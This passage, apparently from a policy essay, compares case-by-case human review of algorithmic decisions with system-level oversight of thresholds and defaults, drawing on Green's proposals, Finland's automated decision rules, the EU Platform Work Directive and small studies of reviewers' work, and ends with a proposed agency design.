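Reports conflict on whether Germany, SCHUFA's home country, supported the Council text. The Paypers says it did, but netzpolitik.org reports that it voted against the text, together with Austria and Estonia. The second account is more convincing because it quotes a spokeswoman for Germany's digital ministry, who said the text was not ambitious enough. Her ministry wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and simpler GDPR rules for smaller businesses, so its opposition is not evidence that it wanted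 to defend Article 22.

Even if the final law leaves Article 22 alone, the Commission has another opportunity to propose changes through its "Digital Fitness Check", a review of how the EU's digital laws work together. *Datenschutz-Reform* reported that the Commission had already suggested this review could lead to a larger reform of data protection.

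## Would oversight of thresholds and defaults work better than review of cases?

European law sometimes lets a person challenge a credit score, but rarely the cutoff that a bank applies to it. In case-level review, a person checks one decision at a time. Under system-level oversight, an institution would check the cutoff itself, along with the defaults, the error rates and the effects of the whole process.

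Oversight of thresholds and defaults works better for mistakes that share a cause, while review of cases works better for those that don't. Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 1,000 of them wrong. In 500 of those, the claimants work in schools and earn nothing in the holidays, but the software assumes that they earn all year. The other 500 mistakes each have their own cause. A reviewer who notices one of the school cases corrects only that claim, while someone who changes the assumption corrects all 500. Finding the faulty assumption needn't take long, because a random sample of 60 files has about a 95% chance of including at least one school case, though the person reading it still has to recognise the problem. The other 500 claimants would still each need someone to look at their file.

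### Green's two stages

Green proposes making system-level oversight the main safeguard for government algorithms. Under what he calls institutional oversight, an agency must justify an algorithm in writing before using it in a high-stakes decision. The public or a democratically accountable body must then approve the plan.

Green would first require the agency to show that an algorithm belongs in the decision. He would ban some uses, however accurate the software. For other uses, he asks how much the decision depends on judging individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed tests on the actual task, and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development process. The standard is higher when a mistake would do more harm.

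| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with an algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, with an algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Deciding whether a Dutch student lives at the registered address takes little discretion, because it is mostly a question of fact. But by 2017 DUO's score no longer clearly predicted misuse among the students it still covered, which puts it in the first row. Under Green's rule, DUO would have had to either show that the score improved its staff's selections or stop using it.

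An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together must also test the combination. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the tool, followed by continued monitoring. In 2022, he found no policy that required such tests before use. The Home Office's asylum pilot would not have been a sufficient test, because caseworkers saw only interview summaries that specialists had already screened.

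For the second stage, Green points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants to use a surveillance technology must report to the City Council on the technology's uses and effects. The Council discusses the report in public and then approves or rejects the plan. State and federal agencies could instead use the public comment procedure that applies to ordinary regulations.

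Green wants senior officials to answer for these choices, and a wrongful arrest in Detroit shows why. Police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief and the companies that produced the system all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Even if a detective was careless with one match, only the department's leaders could decide whether to rely on a system that was wrong so often.

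Green doubts that better reviewers would make oversight of thresholds and defaults unnecessary, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. He notes that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In Allegheny County, a partial counterexample, call staff noticed wrong scores because they could read records that the faulty software had missed. Reviewers who have information the software lacks can catch some of its mistakes even if they don't predict better overall.

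Green's proposal doesn't fully cover thresholds and defaults, because the public approves a system before anyone uses it and these settings can change later. ICE removed the recommendation to release from its detention software after using the software for four years. Green would have agencies keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm, but he doesn't specify which later changes would need new approval.

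### What a person with the file can do

Suppose two parents have each missed four appointments with a family support service, and the software gives them the same score. One of them was in hospital. Moving the threshold can't separate them. A designer could add a field for hospital stays, but the next parent will have a reason nobody anticipated. Binns argued in 2020 that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical questions and context, and Green agrees.

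A reviewer can also answer to the person affected, whereas even a good annual audit of error rates gives that person nobody to talk to. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that debates about human oversight focus on the official who uses the software. Ji would also ask whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision.

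Green cites the law professor Aziz Huq for the view that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. One reason for caution is that a person may decide worse than software would. The Dutch officials who gave a woman a smaller grant because she could sew her own clothes were using their own judgment. Under a more modest right to have a person reconsider and explain a decision, software could still handle routine claims.

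The number of cases a reviewer should see depends on the purpose of the review. A reviewer looking for faults in the software can work from a sample, while one who answers to claimants must be available to every claimant who asks but needn't open the other files. Routinely signing off every case serves neither purpose. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, draw on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux that supports this point. In the taxonomy, a person who must approve every output is part of the process that produces it, whereas an overseer stands outside that process and can correct the result in real time, afterwards, or by limiting in advance what the system may do. On this account, someone who checks a threshold before it takes effect is as much an overseer as someone who reopens a case.

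### Finland's recorded decisions

Finland lets public agencies decide some cases without a human reviewer, and regulates the system instead. Its parliament approved the rules on 23 February 2023. They took effect on 1 May, and agencies had 18 months to adapt systems already in use, according to the pension company Varma's *Automated decision-making*.

Software may decide a matter only if no part of it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. A person must normally be able to ask the authority to correct the result, unless the software granted their request. The authority must also formally decide to start using the system. Section 28d of the information management act, as reproduced by the software vendor Cyberday, requires this decision to state the legal grounds, the supporting documents, the date and the person who made it. The authority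 must make a new decision if it later changes something that affects whether the legal conditions are still met. This partly closes the gap in Green's proposal.

KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) describes an example of such oversight. The KEHA Centre, an agency in Finland's employment administration, wanted software to issue the statements that benefit payers use when they decide on unemployment benefit. Its decision on the software names the head of unit who presented the matter and the director who approved it. For at least five years after a case closes, the agency must be able to show which rules decided it and where an official took part. The rules include the criteria for sending cases to an official, so Finnish law requires agencies to document routing too.

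A jobseeker can learn from this document who is responsible, but little about how well the system works. The KEHA Centre states that it has tested the procedure and ensured non-discrimination, but gives no test results or error rates. It describes the selection criteria only in general terms, giving discrepancies in the jobseeker's information as the example. Nobody can appeal against the decision itself, though a jobseeker can ask the employment authority to reconsider a statement, or can appeal against the benefit decision that relies on it.

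The Finnish rules also cover less than they first seem to. The KEHA Centre and Traficom, the transport and communications agency, use only fixed rules for these decisions, with no machine learning. A learned risk score like DWP's would be a much harder test of the law. At PRH, the patent and registration office, software prepares some draft decisions that an official then checks and finalises. PRH says this isn't automated decision-making under the act, so the duty to record a deployment decision presumably doesn't apply, although the draft could shape the result as much as the British asylum tools might. In Finland, as under New York's Local Law 144, involving a person can take a system outside the rules that would expose its design.

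### Canada and the Platform Work Directive

Other laws require checks at both levels. According to Green's account of its 2021 version, the Canadian directive requires a human to make the final decision in high-risk cases and also requires an advance assessment of the algorithm's accuracy and fairness. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act also provided for an advance assessment, and for further evaluation once a system was in use. Green objects that rules like these examine the algorithm on its own. An agency could pass such an assessment without finding out what its staff do when they see the score.

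The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), puts oversight of patterns and review of individual cases in separate articles. Under the article on human oversight, platforms must monitor and evaluate how decisions their systems take or support affect working conditions and equal treatment, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. They need enough staff for this, with the training and authority to override the system. According to National Law Review, they must carry out the evaluation at least every two years and share the results with workers' representatives, and with workers who ask.

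The other article gives individuals, such as a suspended driver, the right to human review. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) adds that the directive bans firing by algorithm and that companies must consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change these systems.

The duty to consult may matter more than the evaluation. An app that adjusts its fraud threshold every month would use 24 settings in the two years between evaluations, and a report on average effects would not show the effect of each one. Consultation could happen before each change, but only if moving a threshold counts as a substantial change, which platforms will presumably dispute.

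Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to the Hungarian news site 444 (*Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few had already put parts of the directive into law. Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft by late November.

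The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for delays with a separate directive on whistleblowers. But platforms may not comply even where a national law is passed on time. If the two years run from the deadline, the first evaluations may not appear until late 2028, so it is too early to know whether they will lead companies to change a threshold. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) points out that, in the meantime, workers can lose their income overnight when an app deactivates their accounts.

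### Four objections to system-level oversight

An assessment can be a formality, just as a signature can. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* expects tests of human oversight to range from simple checklists to expensive experiments, and an agency with a deadline will prefer the checklist. The KEHA Centre's decision reads like a completed checklist, so readers can't tell from it whether the system is good. An empty assessment would be harder to write if it had to include the error rates, the number of cases behind them and the results for different groups.

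Assessments are also open to capture, because the agency that wants the system usually writes them, often with information from the company that sells it, and can choose measures that make the system look good. DUO reported on effectiveness every year but never measured the effect on different groups. An outside checker helps if it has some independence. In New York, the State Comptroller's staff found far more potential problems under Local Law 144 than the responsible city department had found at the same companies.

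Public participation may also be limited. DUO's criteria were public for 11 years before anyone pointed out that they might affect some groups more than others. People who might one day claim a benefit don't follow consultations about software, and Green concedes that getting the public properly involved remains an unsolved problem. Organised groups do take part, with mixed results. Before the Commission published its draft AI Act, 62 civil society organisations asked for bans in five areas. According to Green, the draft permitted most of the uses they had listed and labelled them "high-risk". Workers' representatives may do better than the general public, because they have a reason to read the report and members who know how the app affected them.

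The hardest objection to answer is that system-level oversight offers no remedy to an individual. Banning facial recognition in Detroit would protect future suspects but wouldn't undo an arrest already made. In the invented overpayment example, raising the threshold from B back to A prevents 1,410 wrongful findings, more than most training programmes could achieve. But threshold A still produces 1,260 wrongful findings, and each person affected needs someone who will read their file and can change the result.

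### What helps the people who do the checking

Two recent studies looked at oversight as a job. Both are small, so they are better evidence of how oversight can go wrong than of how often it does.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most started marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the system's. They found this slow and frustrating, and later agreed that checking a well-chosen subset of the answers would have made more sense.

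The participants' choice of what to review affected who benefited. One checked tests with full marks, which seemed efficient but could only lower students' grades, and felt bad about it. Another looked for students whom the system might have failed wrongly, and felt happier afterwards. Each review was again one-sided, on a small scale. If an agency lets each reviewer choose what to check, the reviewers will decide which errors get corrected without any discussion.

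When the participants designed their own screens, one of the four groups separated finding errors from fixing them, and two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test so that nobody would feel obliged to mark them all. Removing the button makes sense for a reviewer who checks only a sample, but it also strengthens the default, because the system's mark stands whenever the reviewer does nothing. It would therefore be a poor choice where the law requires a real decision on every case.

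The 2026 study by Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had enough freedom and could manage the workload. They disliked the repetition and, above all, not knowing whether their comments changed anything. The researchers used the comments to update the assistant once, late in the term, and tutors then found the purpose of the work clearer.

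New screen features helped in some ways. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, and a page for sharing odd cases gave them a sense of community. But the eight tutors had these features for only about three weeks, and eight people are too few for statistical tests.

Tutors could not settle what counted as a good answer by using the interface. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and seen it the opposite way in another. Tutors asked for a common standard so that their judgments would be fair. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and show where reviewers disagree, but somebody in charge has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it. If nobody does, whoever reviews the case makes the choice. A benefits agency would therefore need to write down how much evidence justifies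 a refusal before asking 25 people to apply that standard.

Green also reports some experimental support for asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the recommendation. Asking first takes extra time on every case, so it suits a sample or the most serious decisions better than a long queue.

### A design that uses both levels

An agency could combine these ideas without a new law. The hypothetical agency with 100,000 recipients, 25 reviewers and 5,000 flagged cases a year shows what this would involve.

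It would start with a log of upstream choices. Every threshold, default, queue rule, screen layout and prompt gets an owner, who is a named person with the power to change it. This also deals with inherited settings that nobody remembers choosing, because somebody has to adopt them or remove them. An entry for lowering the threshold from A to B might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
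| Owner | The head of the overpayments team, by name |
| Reason | The team has doubled in size |
| Expected effect in a year | 5,000 more people flagged, 300 of them overpaid |
| Value judgement | Missing an overpayment is about 16 times as bad as a needless check |
| Trial | The new threshold applies to a random half of recipients for three months |
| Reverse the change if | Fewer than 4% of the extra cases are real overpayments |

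The trial would flag about 625 extra people. If the true overpayment rate among such people is 6%, as the owner expects, the measured rate is unlikely to fall below 4% by chance.

Only some changes need outside scrutiny. Before making a change, the owner can run last year's cases through the old and new settings and count how many would take a different route. If more than, say, 1% would, the change would go to an outside auditor or to representatives of the people affected. Moving from A to B reroutes 5% of cases, so it would need this scrutiny. The trial is still necessary because a rerun can't show how reviewers will respond to the new setting.

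**Random review below the threshold** would show what the system misses. A simple random sample of 1,000 of the 95,000 unflagged people would include only about 53 from the band just below threshold A, and about 3 of those would have a real overpayment, which is too few to decide whether to move the threshold. If the agency takes 600 people from that band and 400 from everyone further down, it should find about 36 overpayments in the band, enough to put the true share between roughly 4% and 8%. Its estimate of the total number missed would be less precise, so the agency has to decide which estimate matters more. Reviewers should check records rather than visit homes, since most of these people have done nothing wrong. Finnish Customs already does something similar, using both risk criteria and random checks to select cases for staff that software could decide.

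Of the 5,000 flagged cases, 250 would also go to a second reviewer for the kind of blind review described earlier.

**Reviewers could trigger a system check.** Suppose a fault in the income data affects 1% of flagged cases, or 50 a year. Each of the 25 reviewers would see only about 2 and would probably put them down to chance. If reviewers recorded a short reason for every decision in a shared list, they could see the pattern. Any reviewer could then ask for a check, and the owner would have to reply in writing within, say, ten working days. The reply could also keep reviewers engaged, since the tutors lost interest when they couldn't tell whether anyone used their comments. Time spent on these requests should not count against a reviewer's case targets.

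When a check confirms a fault, the owner corrects the setting, finds the earlier decisions that relied on it and reopens them. The owner can find those decisions only if the agency has recorded which rules it used to decide each case, as Finland requires. Reopening them gives a remedy to people who never appealed, perhaps because they didn't know anything was wrong. Anyone with an adverse decision would keep the right to have it reviewed by someone who can change it, and the reasons behind successful appeals would also go into the shared list.

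No agency seems to do all of this, so its effect is a guess based on the parts. The extra work is easier to estimate. The random and blind reviews come to 1,250 cases, or a quarter of the team's yearly workload. The agency would have to hire about six more reviewers or flag 1,250 fewer people. To flag fewer, it would have to raise the threshold, and the owner would have to log the change and give a reason.
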